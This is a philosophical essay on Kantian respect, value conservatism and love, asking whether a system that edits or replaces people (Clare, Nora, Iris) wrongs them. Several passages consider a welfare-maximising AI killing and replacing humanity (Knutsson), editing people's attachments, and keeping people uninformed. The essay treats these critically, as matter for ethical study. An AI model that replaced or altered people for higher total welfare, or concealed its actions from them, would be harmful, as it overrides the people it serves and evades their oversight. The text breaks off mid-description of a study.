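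Noggle (1999), in *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons*, raises a similar worry and compares Kantian respect to a mass mailing addressed to anonymous "occupants". On Noggle's reading of Kant, what a person cares about affects how one helps them but is not part of what one respects.

Velleman answers Dillon by distinguishing between judging that something has a value and appreciating that value. One can judge that everyone has the same value for the same reason, and still hold that appreciating it properly means attending to each person individually and refusing to exchange one for another.

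Debts work similarly. If two friends have each lent you £10, you owe them the same amount for the same reason, but paying one of them £20 leaves the other unpaid. Walters (2026), in *Love and the Basis of Dignity*, likewise describes respect as a duty owed to particular people. Breaking a promise to ring your mother wrongs her, whereas taking a sledgehammer to Michelangelo's David would be wrong without wronging a particular person. So if a system gets rid of A and treats E with perfect respect, it still hasn't given A what it owed A. This is a good answer to Dillon on exchange, but it doesn't help with the earlier case in which A dies of an illness and E moves in, since nobody there has failed in a duty.

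Many Kantians assume that persons are not interchangeable, but Merritt concedes in *Love, Respect, and Individuals* that Kant never says exactly this. In the passage on price and dignity, humanity is what has no equivalent. Since everyone shares humanity, Kant may mean only that nothing of another kind, such as comfort or wit, can replace a rational being. That would leave open whether one rational being can replace another.

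Merritt also thinks that Velleman dismisses Dillon too quickly. Velleman later wrote that the people we love are the ones we succeed in perceiving as persons, while we merely believe that the rest are persons. Merritt infers that, on this account, we don't respect individuals, only beings that we judge to belong to the right class.

### Looking again

Merritt's own answer draws on the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant says there that someone could avoid ever using others merely as means and still be indifferent to them. Such a person falls short of virtue, which also takes love, but is not vicious. Merritt understands this love as a standing readiness to be glad that other people exist. Suppose you are hurrying along a narrow pavement and a stranger is coming towards you. You remind yourself that the stranger has somewhere to get to as well, and you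 stand aside. You have shown respect, yet you would rather the stranger weren't there. A virtuous person would also stand aside, but with some openness to the stranger's being there.

Merritt finds further support in a passage where Kant says that we have duties only to persons we can meet in experience. "The human being as such" is an idea, not someone we could meet, so Merritt concludes that only attention to actual people can guide us in becoming good. This relies heavily on a passage that Kant wrote mainly to deny that we have duties to animals or to God. The point about gladness is a stronger reason against exchange, because nobody can be glad that A exists while preferring a plan in which A does not. But a person who is ready to be glad of others in this way would welcome E just as warmly, so this readiness does not explain why B should care which of them comes home.

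The idea that respect needs this sort of attention comes largely from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Merritt retells a story from Murdoch's *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) about a woman, M, who dislikes her son's wife, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully and lets none of this show. D later emigrates or dies, so the rest of the story happens only in M's mind. M admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps prejudiced and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Although D has not changed, M gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

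M has eased the friction with D without altering or replacing her. If D still lived nearby, M would now enjoy her visits. This option was missing from the four ways of raising A and B's average score, because in each of them people's views of one another were fixed unless the system altered them.

A system could try to produce the same result by editing M. Afterwards she would say the same things about D, but the edit would have made D seem delightful whether or not D was. Murdoch uses "attention" for an effort that succeeds only so far as M sees D justly. Merritt adds that nobody else can do this for M, although a friend might help by pointing things out, as Martin's did by mentioning that Martin never asked about Clare's work. An AI assistant could perhaps be that kind of friend.

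However, a system that prompted M to look again at D could not be sure that M would come to like her, because M might find that D really is rude. In a passage Velleman quotes, Murdoch says people should settle by "really looking" such questions as whether to continue an unhappy marriage for the sake of the children, and sometimes the answer must be no. A system scored on reducing friction would have reason to keep prompting M until she liked D, and to give the same advice to someone whose partner was cruel.

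### A more agreeable Clare

It is harder to say what respect requires when an edit keeps the same person and leaves her ability to reason intact. For example, Clare enjoys contradicting Martin at dinner, and he finds this exhausting. One night a system replaces her taste for contradiction with a liking for agreement. The next morning she sincerely praises his plan for the garden. She still reasons as well as ever, sets her own goals and keeps her promises.

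If the system did this to improve Martin's evenings, it seems to have used Clare merely as a means. She was asleep, so she could neither share in its purpose nor refuse. Kant also tells us to adopt other people's ends as our own, but the system instead imposed its end on Clare.

The charge would mostly fail if Clare had agreed to the edit because she too was tired of quarrelling. But the formula also covers how people treat themselves. Kant argues that suicide to escape misery is wrong because it uses one's own person as a means to keeping life bearable while it lasts. A strict Kantian might ask whether Clare was treating her character in a similar way. Kant sets aside cases such as amputating a limb to save one's life, so he presumably doesn't mean to forbid every alteration.

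Now suppose the system acted without asking, but for Clare's own good. The charge that it used her then applies no better than it did to the AI that wanted only Stephen's happiness. If the objection is that the system failed to respect her rational nature, its defender can reply that her rational nature is unimpaired.

Noggle's account of how Kantian agents choose makes the difficulty clearer. Reason alone can't tell someone whether to take up law or philosophy. Noggle thinks that, on the most plausible reading, a person's desires supply candidate ends, and the person rejects the irrational or immoral ones and adopts the rest. The system altered the candidates and left the selection to Clare. She notices a wish to agree with Martin, sees nothing wrong with it and adopts it. Kant even says in the *Groundwork* that every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations. But in the later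 *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he called natural inclinations good in themselves and said that it would be harmful and blameworthy to root them out.

A Kantian could answer that contradicting Martin was already one of Clare's ends. Perhaps she had thought about it and decided that a good marriage needs some argument. Erasing that decision interferes with her use of reason even if her ability to reason survives, much as tearing up a voter's ballot wrongs her even if she can vote again next year. This reply is convincing for commitments that people have thought about, but less so for traits that nobody chooses, such as a quick temper or a loud laugh. Noggle points out that most people never chose to be devoted to their families either. If only deliberate choices counted, deciding when to go for a milkshake would deserve more respect than that devotion.

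Noggle also objects that Kant treats all of a person's optional ends as equally external to the self. Noggle could give up tennis without much trouble, but giving up on the welfare of his family would change his whole approach to life. If both ends are equally external to him, it is hard to explain why an edit that removed his concern for his family would be a worse wrong than one that removed his interest in tennis.

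Velleman's account suggests another objection. If respect means valuing people as they already are, then a system that compares possible versions of Clare and installs the best one is treating her as a product. This is probably the most promising Kantian objection, because it applies whichever trait the system removed and whoever was meant to benefit. But teachers and doctors also want people to change, often for those people's own sake, and Velleman allows for this. He also locates a person's value in their rational nature, and regards their looks and manner as expressions of it. Callcut complains that this makes a person's distinctive features marginal. The same complaint applies in Clare's case, since on Velleman's account the edit has changed how she expresses her value but not the value itself.

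Some philosophers would stop basing respect on a capacity. Dean, in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, suggests that many attempts to base duties on respect for a capacity depend on an ambiguity, and doubts that this is the best reading of Kant's ethics overall. Walters objects that if dignity rests on rational agency, infants, people in comas and people with severe cognitive disabilities lack it. A rule against editing with the same basis would fail to protect the people least able to object. Walters proposes that being human is enough, because all human beings are fit to be loved and whatever is lovable is valuable. This protects many more people, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with the edit, since Clare is human and lovable both before and after it.

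Noggle proposes that a person's particular identity also has fundamental moral importance. The size of the edit would then matter. Clare would change a little if she lost her taste for contradiction. If the system replaced her humour, loyalties and ambitions in a single night, it would come close to exchanging her for another woman with her memories. It would be hard to distinguish these two edits under a theory that requires respect only for her capacity to reason.

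## Is anything lost when something better takes a person's place?

Nora lives alone on a remote island, and nobody elsewhere remembers her. If she goes on living, the rest of her life will be good, containing 60 units of welfare. A system could kill her painlessly in her sleep and give her house and food to Iris, a newly created woman whose life would contain 61. Iris would never learn that Nora had existed.

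A Kantian can object that dignity has no equivalent, although it is unclear whether this protects Nora herself or only the humanity she shares with Iris. People who judge acts by their results have a more obvious difficulty objecting to the swap, because it seems to have the better result.

### Sixty against sixty-one

According to total utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative produces a greater sum of well-being minus suffering. If W is everyone else's welfare plus what Nora has already enjoyed, leaving her alone gives W + 60 and the swap gives W + 61, so the theory requires the swap. It would still require the swap if Iris's life contained only 60.01. Nobody who existed before the swap gains anything from it, whereas B gained when the system replaced A with someone easier to please.

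In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer asked whether breeding another happy animal can make up for killing one. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) quotes Singer's image of sentient beings as containers, in which "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" so long as the contents can be moved to another without spilling. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, used the image to criticise utilitarians, who he said regard animals and people as cups that don't matter because only the drink in them has value.

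Chappell (2010) separates the complaint that utilitarians value experiences and not the people who have them from the complaint that they treat people as fungible. A utilitarian could answer the first and still face the second, since someone might care about pleasure only because it is good for people and yet be willing to exchange one person for another. Chappell (2009) was willing to think of chickens as mere instruments to total animal welfare, but denied that utilitarians must think of people this way.

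In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) applies the problem to everyone at once. In a case called Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with others, such as genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right if it made the future sum of well-being even slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering, but the theory still implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with a slightly happier population.

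Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Critics have long objected that it would favour destroying the world, and Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to such objections. Whether or not he is right, the cases are awkward for anyone who wants a system to maximise total welfare.

Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who welcomes the idea of wiser and happier beings taking humanity's place and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may mean a gradual and peaceful succession. A person can welcome such successors and still object to dying to make room for them. Knutsson argues that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that producing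 extra happiness does not justify killing.

Others reply that killing everyone is very unlikely to have the best results in practice. This is surely true for human plotters, but it depends on limits that a powerful system might not have. Knutsson describes an artificial general intelligence with roughly utilitarian values that uses people as raw material, takes the resources they live on, or kills them to stop them interfering. A careful and peaceful approach would plausibly be better even for a utilitarian, but an agent might one day be confident enough in such a system to let it go ahead.

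Utilitarians can also recommend that people train themselves never to consider such things. This changes how people should decide, but not which act is right. Knutsson adds that the best habits vary from person to person, so a president might do better to stay prepared to kill when enough is at stake. The same is presumably true of a machine that could foresee results unusually well.

### What a utilitarian can add to the sum

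Most killings leave people grieving and afraid. If Nora had a sister whose grief would lower the total by 5 units, the swap would give W + 56 and the system would leave Nora alone. But Nora would then be safe only because she had a sister. Grief and fear also give no protection against the largest swaps, because killing everyone at once leaves nobody to grieve.

Chappell suggests that utilitarians improve their account of why death is bad. Besides preventing future pleasures, death interrupts plans and projects, and this could be bad in itself. Suppose Nora is halfway through a book about the island's birds, and leaving it unfinished counts as a loss of 10. Iris's life would then have to contain more than 70. This explains why killing someone is worse than failing to create someone. But an optimiser could avoid the loss by waiting until Nora had finished the book, or perhaps by removing her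 wish to finish it.

A bigger change is to leave Iris out of the calculation. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a person-affecting form of consequentialism, on which one ought to maximise benefits to people who already exist or will exist whatever one does. On this view, the swap counts as a loss of 60 for Nora with no gain to anyone, because Iris will exist only if the system creates her. It would be wrong even if Iris's life contained 1,000.

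The view gives the right answer about Nora, but it has trouble with other cases. If Iris's life were going to be pure misery, her suffering would count for nothing too, unless the view treats bad lives differently from good ones. Bostrom and Ord also find it hard to deny that deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive disability would be a bad idea, even though a different embryo would have become a different person. They allow that effects on existing people might explain why it would be a bad idea.

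Chappell keeps Iris in the calculation and asks what a good utilitarian would care about. Suppose Bob is in agony. One utilitarian wants to relieve it so that there is less agony in the world, and another because it is bad for Bob. If both came to believe, oddly, that this pain was good for Bob in itself, only the second would lose the reason to relieve it. Chappell thinks utilitarians should care about Bob, which means seeing people as more than places where pleasure and pain occur.

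The remaining complaint is about fungibility. In another of Chappell's examples, Connie has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. She feels indifferent because the total will be the same either way, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake. The two victims are separate ends, so she ought to feel torn between them, whereas a person can reasonably be indifferent between a massage for the left foot and one for the right because both serve the same end.

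On Chappell's theory, called token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate final good, meaning it is good for its own sake. A large benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another, but it does not cancel the harm. Someone who harms one person to help another therefore has something to regret, unlike someone who invests $5 to earn $10.

Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that the rival view is a straw man. Total well-being just is the well-being of all the individuals, so anyone who values the total for its own sake seems to value each person's share for its own sake too. But in the massage example, people can want some pleasure without caring which foot it comes from, which suggests that wanting a total doesn't always involve wanting each part for its own sake.

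On this theory Nora's death is a real loss, and a better replacement doesn't make it a smaller one. But replacing her still scores 61, against 60 for keeping her. An optimiser that has a separate goal for each person and adds the results together will rank the options exactly as one with a single goal would, so regret over her death makes no difference to what it does.

Chappell leaves open whether utilitarians should also prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones, but the paper's discussion of merely possible people gives some basis for that preference. If Iris never exists, there is nobody for whose sake one could have wanted her to be happy. Chappell suggests that one might instead want her to be happy for the sake of the world. The 60 and the 61 therefore represent different kinds of reason, although they count in the same way towards the sum.

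### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This value conservatism isn't a party-political view, and Cohen was a socialist.

Cohen's main idea is that people can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. This person has treated the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Cohen also points out that nobody can decide to cherish something only until something better comes along. People can predict that their affection will end that way, but if they plan on it, they don't cherish the thing at all.

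Cohen also thinks that things can have personal value because of their relation to someone, like the old pencil eraser he was fond of. He thinks, too, that people should accept some things as given and not treat everything as material to shape.

Utilitarians can easily accommodate personal value. If Bob loves a painting, destroying it makes Bob worse off, and they can count that loss. They can also deny that valuable things deserve cherishing before anyone is attached to them. On this view, attachments are good for people to have, but nothing about a valuable object requires anyone to form one. This seems reasonable for paintings but less reasonable for Nora, whose death seems regrettable for her sake even though nobody is attached to her. Chappell's pluralism allows for that regret. So a pluralist can agree with Cohen that the swap involves a loss, and disagree only about whether this loss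 should ever be decisive when the replacement is better.

Nebel finds a gap in Cohen's argument. Suppose you value a dress you own because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it in acquiring another dress that was also hers. You could accept this calmly without caring only about some abstract quantity of value. So even if people should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, it does not follow that they should keep the ones they have.

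Samuel Scheffler, a moral philosopher, fills this gap with an account of valuing. Valuing something involves seeing oneself as having reason to preserve it. It also involves attachment, and people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with. Nobody can be acquainted with a replacement that does not exist yet, so these reasons favour what already exists.

Nebel argues instead that some things, people above all, are worth caring about for their own sake, which Nebel calls having status-value. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and so to preserve it when and because continuing to exist is good for it, even if an equally worthy replacement is available. Nebel is inclined to include artworks, friendships and ecosystems, but does not insist on this.

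Nebel compares the three views on cases where most people's judgements are fairly firm.

| Case | Cohen: preserve existing things of value | Scheffler: preserve valuable things that we value | Nebel: preserve things with status-value when this is good for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandcastle that could last for ever | Preserve it | Let it go, if we value it partly because it will not last | Let it go, if lasting for ever is not good for it |
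| A pleasant sensation that a better one could replace | Some reason to keep it | No reason, since we are not attached to it | No reason, since it lacks status-value |
| All Souls College, changed beyond recognition but restorable | Some reason to keep the changed college | Restore it while people are attached to the old college | Restore it if the old college is more worth caring about |
| A wilderness that nobody has seen or values | Preserve it | No reason | Preserve it, if it has status-value and a good of its own |

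Cohen's principle has implausible implications in the first three cases. He could reply that a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable than an ordinary one. But then the reason for letting the sandcastle go would be its value, not the sandcastle itself, and his principle was meant to be about caring for the thing itself.

Nobody minds when a better pleasure replaces another, because a pleasure is good for whoever feels it and, unlike a person, has no interests of its own. Chappell similarly observes that people may regard their own interests at different times as fungible. Total utilitarianism treats exchanges between lives much as most people treat exchanges within one life.

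Scheffler's view has trouble with the wilderness case, and Nora's case is similar because nobody else values her. She presumably values her own life, and other people have independent reasons not to harm her. But if dying harmed her only by taking away what she was attached to, a system could avoid that harm by weakening her attachments first.

### Bringing back what was there before

Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen was a fellow, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Just afterwards, someone can reverse the changes. Cohen would surely want them reversed, but his principle favours the college that now exists.

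Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, objects that Nebel's answer works only because the new college is worse. If it were equally valuable, it would have the same status as the old one, and Nebel's principle would give no special reason to go back. Quigley thinks attachment better explains the wish to restore things. People remain attached to what they have lost, and the wish fades as they get used to its replacement.

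With people, I would not count the lack of a special reason to go back as a fault.

Suppose the system has already made the swap and could bring Nora back, but only by ending Iris's life. However wrong the swap was, Iris now has as much to lose as Nora had, and many people would hesitate to kill her to undo it. This gives a great advantage to a system that acts first. By the time Stephen woke in his cell, the woman in the corner already existed, and any plan to restore the old world had to account for her.

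### Why Iris has nothing to gain

Nebel's view needs a further premise, that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. Without it, the reasoning against replacing Nora would also support creating Iris. Living on would be better for Nora by 60 and coming into existence would be better for Iris by 61, so concern for both would again favour the swap by one unit. With the premise, Nora would lose 60 if she were replaced, but Iris would gain nothing by being created, and never creating her would be worse for no one.

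Nebel argues that death can still be bad for Nora, even though it also ends in non-existence, because its badness depends on comparing two possible lives. Nora's life might contain 50 units in all if she dies tonight and 110 if she lives on. Both lives would be hers, and the longer one is better for her. Iris has no second, shorter life to compare with the one the system might give her.

Ingmar Persson rejects Nebel's premise. Bykvist and Campbell (2020) report in *Persson's merely possible persons* that he takes people who never exist to be merely possible beings, for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. They reply that his argument, as he states it, has false premises and is invalid. But they also point out that if existing can be worse for someone than not existing, it is easy to justify the apparent fact that creating a miserable person makes the world worse. If Nebel's premise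 holds for bad lives as well as good ones, this needs a different explanation. One could appeal to the complaint that the miserable person would have once she existed, but then it is unclear why a happy person's gladness should not count in the same way.

A utilitarian can accept the premise and still say that the swap improves the world without benefiting anyone. Nebel thinks this treats goodness like mass. Replacing one 3-gram object with another loses no mass, and if people were only locations for goodness, replacing one with another would lose no goodness. Nebel holds instead that each person's good is a distinct quantity, and that the reason to promote it comes from that person. This is close to Chappell's pluralism, except that Nebel thinks a person's good gives no reason to create her.

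The argument gives a reason not to replace Nora, but a much weaker one not to edit Clare, because it depends on what is good for Clare, and a taste for agreeing with Martin might well be good for her. Cohen's idea of accepting the given applies more directly to Clare's case. Quigley quotes Cohen's remark that an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Cohen illustrates this attitude with a man who slowly replaces the flesh of his body with artificial parts.

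Quigley's modest defence of this idea is that people who are always trying to improve on what they have tend to be less happy than people who are content with it. This gives an optimiser no reason to restrain itself for its own sake, because it has no contentment to lose. But people living under it could lose theirs if they knew that the system might replace any part of their lives, or replace them. A system that counted only their happiness could prevent that loss by not telling them.

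### Counting history as value

In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass asks whether consequentialists need to disagree with Cohen about most of his cases. They can hold that a thing's history adds to its final value. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is plausibly more valuable than a similar pen without that history, so exchanging it for a slightly better pen would lower total value. The old traditions of All Souls may also have value of their own, besides being good for morale.

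This approach also gives a simple test for when to replace something. If a historic building is a fire hazard and repairs would be extremely expensive, one adds up its historical, aesthetic and practical value and compares the total with the value of a modern replacement. Conservatives agree that some old buildings should be replaced, so they need a test too. Sass challenges them to find one that isn't just this calculation.

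If Nora's history adds 5 units, swapping her for someone with 61 units becomes wrong, but swapping her for someone with 66 is still right. If the addition grows with each year of a person's life, it protects old people better than infants, which is hard to defend.

Sass thinks the calculation leaves something out. Suppose an old building and a proposed office block are exactly equal in value once every cost and benefit is counted, including the value of history. Demolishing the old building could still seem more regrettable than never putting up the new one. Sass suggests that reasons to preserve historically significant things may be stronger than their value alone would indicate, and that respect for a shared heritage could explain this. That explanation fits buildings and constitutions better than it fits Nora, who matters whether or not she is part of anyone's heritage.

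### Is it only a bias towards what exists?

People may prefer something just because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord review evidence for status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered to exchange it for the other item. About 90% kept what they had, although about half should have received the item they liked less.

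In another study, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs, and 5.8% chose the very reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test for detecting this bias. If people think that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would have bad results overall, they need to explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it, since few levels can be. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, which many people object to raising but hardly any would want to lower.

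Nora's defenders seem to fail this test because they object to exchanging her for someone at 61 and would also object to exchanging her for someone at 59, as though 60 were ideal. But they object to both exchanges because Nora dies, and they would be delighted if the system raised her own welfare to 61. Someone merely biased towards the current level of welfare would resist that improvement too.

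Bostrom and Ord consider a related objection, that a radical increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original one. They answer that growing up also changes children profoundly, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. They concede that their reversal test is less conclusive when the change is very large. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that the test is useful in a narrower range of cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

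A sceptic could also argue that if Iris had existed first, the same people would have defended her against a slightly happier Nora, so their preference does depend on who happens to exist. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) accepts that value conservatism supports such a bias but argues that the bias can be rational. Cohen had tried to exempt his view from the reversal test on the grounds that Bostrom and Ord restrict their argument to the value of consequences. Nebel thinks this fails because doing what one has reason to do can itself make an outcome better.

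Nebel answers that the test exposes only preferences with no deeper reason behind them, and that the existence of something valuable can supply such a reason. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job has reason to regret losing the first children, however good the new ones are, and he would have had no such reason if the first ones had never existed.

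Other attachments to the status quo have no such defence. Nebel imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right without any cost or confusion. People's current habit of driving on the left would hardly be a reason to refuse. Even when we have a reason to preserve something, it may not be strong enough to justify keeping it, so Nebel calls the defence only a partial rescue.

Quigley recounts a case that the philosopher O'Brien devised to test whether existence matters apart from anyone's attachments. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and then stops existing. In the other, it begins to exist at that same moment and lasts for ever. It exists for an infinite time in both, but is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second history, without any personal interest in the matter, has some intuitive support for Cohen. Quigley doubts that such an abstract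 preference can explain how strongly people feel about keeping things. It may help even less with Nora, because the second history is better for nobody, while her survival is better for her.

### How much better would a replacement have to be?

Cohen declined to say how much weight the conservative reason has. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes his explanation that philosophers care more about which ingredients belong in the cake than about the proportions. A system that has to act also needs to know how much weight to give each reason.

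Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the principle as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x has because it exists. The replacement should go ahead only if

y − x > Δ(x)

If Nora's extra weight is 10, a replacement's life has to contain more than 70.

Suppose the system ignores this and replaces Nora with someone at 68. The new woman also gets the extra weight of 10 because she now exists, so her total of 78 exceeds Nora's 70. Bader points out that one would have reason to lament this swap beforehand and to be glad of it afterwards. Ruth's approval of her edited life raised a similar problem, since the edit helped to create her grounds for approving.

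The order of the swaps also matters. Someone at 75 could rightly have replaced Nora, because that is above the 70 needed to replace her. Once the woman at 68 has taken Nora's place, the system should not replace her with someone at 75, because that would now require more than 78. Bader finds it strange that a wrong choice can become one that nobody should correct. This is less strange when the choice concerns people, because wrongly creating someone doesn't make it permissible to kill her.

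Bader also asks whether existing bad things deserve extra hostility, as existing good things deserve extra protection. If so, a series of replacements could make matters worse even though each one looked like an improvement. Something with a value of −10 might count as −13 because it already exists, so it would be right to replace it with something at −12. Once the replacement existed, it would count as −15, so it would be right to replace it with something at −14.

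Bader also asks how the extra weight depends on the value of the thing, which is a serious choice when the thing is a person. If the weight were a tenth of the welfare someone had left, a person with 60 units ahead would get 6 and a sick person with 20 ahead would get 2, so the worse off would have less protection. Giving everyone the same fixed amount avoids this, but nothing in the theory determines what that amount should be.

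Nora's case also involves both a reason to preserve her and the wrongness of killing her. To separate the two, suppose a hospital can pay either to cure Nora, who would then have 60 units of welfare ahead of her, or for fertility treatment that would lead to Iris's birth. Neither choice involves killing anyone, but the reason to preserve Nora could still apply. According to Bader, Cohen thought that conservatism can require people to preserve things, not just avoid destroying them. The views then differ on how good Iris's life must be to justify letting Nora die.

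| View | Iris's life must contain more than |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, including Chappell's simplest version | 60 |
| Total utilitarianism, counting 10 for Nora's interrupted plans | 70 |
| Cohen's conservatism | 60 + Δ |
| The person-affecting view | No amount is enough |

On Nebel's account too, there is no reason to create Iris for her own sake, however large the figure for her, though there may be other reasons to create her. Choosing Nora whatever the figure for Iris seems right when the choice concerns one patient. It is harder to accept choosing slightly longer lives for everyone now alive over the existence of any later generations.

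A finite weight has the opposite weakness, because a powerful enough optimiser can create enough new beings to outweigh it. If each of 8 billion people has 60 units left and gets an extra weight of 1,000, together they count for about 8.5 trillion units, and 140 billion new beings at 61 units each would outweigh them. Tännsjö's sky full of robots could hold many more than that. Keeping the existing people as well would score higher if there were room, but in Knutsson's scenarios the system needs their resources or the matter in their bodies. Increasing the weight only increases the number of new beings the system has to create.

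Bader suggests that Cohen was wrong to look for extra value, and that a more promising view is that existing things have a status others must respect. For people, this comes close to a Kantian limit on what a system may do. Nebel's account helps explain why the limit protects Nora and not merely someone like her. The limit need not be absolute. One could think it right to let Nora die to save a million existing people, who also have lives to lose, and still deny that any number of happier replacements would justify letting her die.

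## Does loving someone mean taking them as they are?

Nora had no friends or family, so nobody else lost anything when the system replaced her. Most people have someone who would refuse a replacement for them. Suppose a system takes Clare away and offers Martin either an exact copy of her, including her memories, or Tess, who is funnier and kinder and likes to spend her evenings reading, as he does. Martin would probably want Clare back, even though, if he loved her for her qualities, the copy ought to suit him just as well and Tess ought to suit him better.

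If the system changes Clare's character instead of replacing her, Martin keeps the same woman but loses some of her qualities. A theory of love on which qualities don't matter can easily explain why he rejects the copy, but it can't easily explain what he has lost when she changes.

### Refusing to trade up

Some philosophers accept that people love one another for their qualities, but reply that substitutes are hard to find. Like Velleman's narrow job description, this scarcity offers no protection against a system that can make people to order.

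Thomas Hurka, who defends a view of this kind, admits it is also puzzling why Clare's intelligence, which is a reason to admire her, would be a reason to want her to be happy. Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, adds that knowing how to handle someone's bad moods is just as valuable in a valet. So the traits on which Tess outscores Clare may be good reasons to enjoy Tess's company without being reasons to love her.

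Nozick wrote in 1974 that love does not transfer to another person with the same characteristics, or even to one who scores higher on them. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he tried to explain why. Lovers form what he calls a "we", a shared identity in which each person's well-being depends on the other's, and they pool some of their rights to decide things alone. Someone who identifies with this "we" can't be willing to trade his partner for a better one, because that would destroy part of himself. Martin would therefore turn down Tess. He would turn down the copy too, because she only seems to remember forming the "we" with him.

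This explanation describes Martin's attitude well, but it gives little reason to protect the marriage once the system has ended it. If he eventually marries Tess and identifies with the new "we", he will be just as unwilling to give her up. The explanation is also slightly self-centred, and Clare might hope he wanted her back for some reason other than keeping himself whole.

Frankfurt drew the more radical conclusion that love neither has reasons nor needs them. Someone who wants to help the poor can help any poor person, but a lover can't accept a substitute in that way. Frankfurt argued that reasons are general, so any quality that gave him a reason to love his children could turn up in other children and give him the same reason to love them. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he wrote that he had loved his children before they were born, and that they were precious to him because he loved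 them. If he is right, neither the copy's likeness nor Tess's superiority gives Martin any reason to switch.

But Martin has no reason to stay, either. If the system edited him overnight so that he loved Tess, Frankfurt could criticise the method but could not say that Martin now loved the wrong woman. Bagley finds love without reasons hard to recognise as love, and borrows the philosopher Troy Jollimore's example of a man devoted to a 1959 baseball card. If the man sees nothing about the card that makes it worth caring about, his devotion seems to be a compulsion.

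Niko Kolodny (2003) argued that love consists in treating a relationship as a reason to care about someone. Martin has such a reason to care about Clare but not about Tess or the copy, because he married Clare twelve years ago and met the other two this morning. His relationship with Clare also explains why he wants her at his table and not some other person of equal worth, which Velleman's account of dignity leaves open.

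Kolodny asks what it would be like to wake up one day and find that your child or closest friend means nothing to you, although neither of you has changed, done anything bad or forgotten the past. He thinks this would be a failure of feeling, like not fearing something that is plainly dangerous. A system that edits attachments could cause this loss of feeling. If it did so to Martin, then on Kolodny's view he would be failing to respond to a reason he still had, even if he felt perfectly well.

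Bagley accepts this account of attachment, which people can also feel towards pets and old cars, but denies that it covers every kind of love. Parents at school recitals enjoy the playing because the child is theirs, and "are not connoisseurs". Clare would feel patronised if Martin enjoyed her jokes for that kind of reason. People also fall in love before they have any relationship to value. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades loves Socrates for a beauty he has glimpsed in him, and Socrates does not return his love.

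In "Love and History" (2010), Christopher Grau also uses the past to explain why a loved person is irreplaceable. He develops Robert Kraut's suggestion that love attaches to a person much as a proper name does. "Clare" refers to the woman whose parents gave her that name, and it would still refer to her if much of what Martin believed about her turned out to be false. Fitting every description of Clare would not make another woman the person the name refers to, or the person Martin loves.

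Suppose the system replaced Clare with a copy a year ago and Martin has only just found out. He has Clare to mourn, after eleven years with her, but he has also spent a year with the copy, who did nothing wrong and whom he may well have come to love. On a historical view, these are two loves, and the second does not make up for losing the first. But the second is real, so a system that waits long enough can give people good reasons to stay with the substitutes it chose. After ten years on Mars, Stephen might have such a reason to stay with the woman from the cell, as well as his old reason to go home.

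### Offering children a copy

People start refusing duplicates at an early age. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom describe showing children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy objects. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching object into it. Some of the children had brought a toy or blanket that they slept with every night. The others had no such object and brought a favourite toy.

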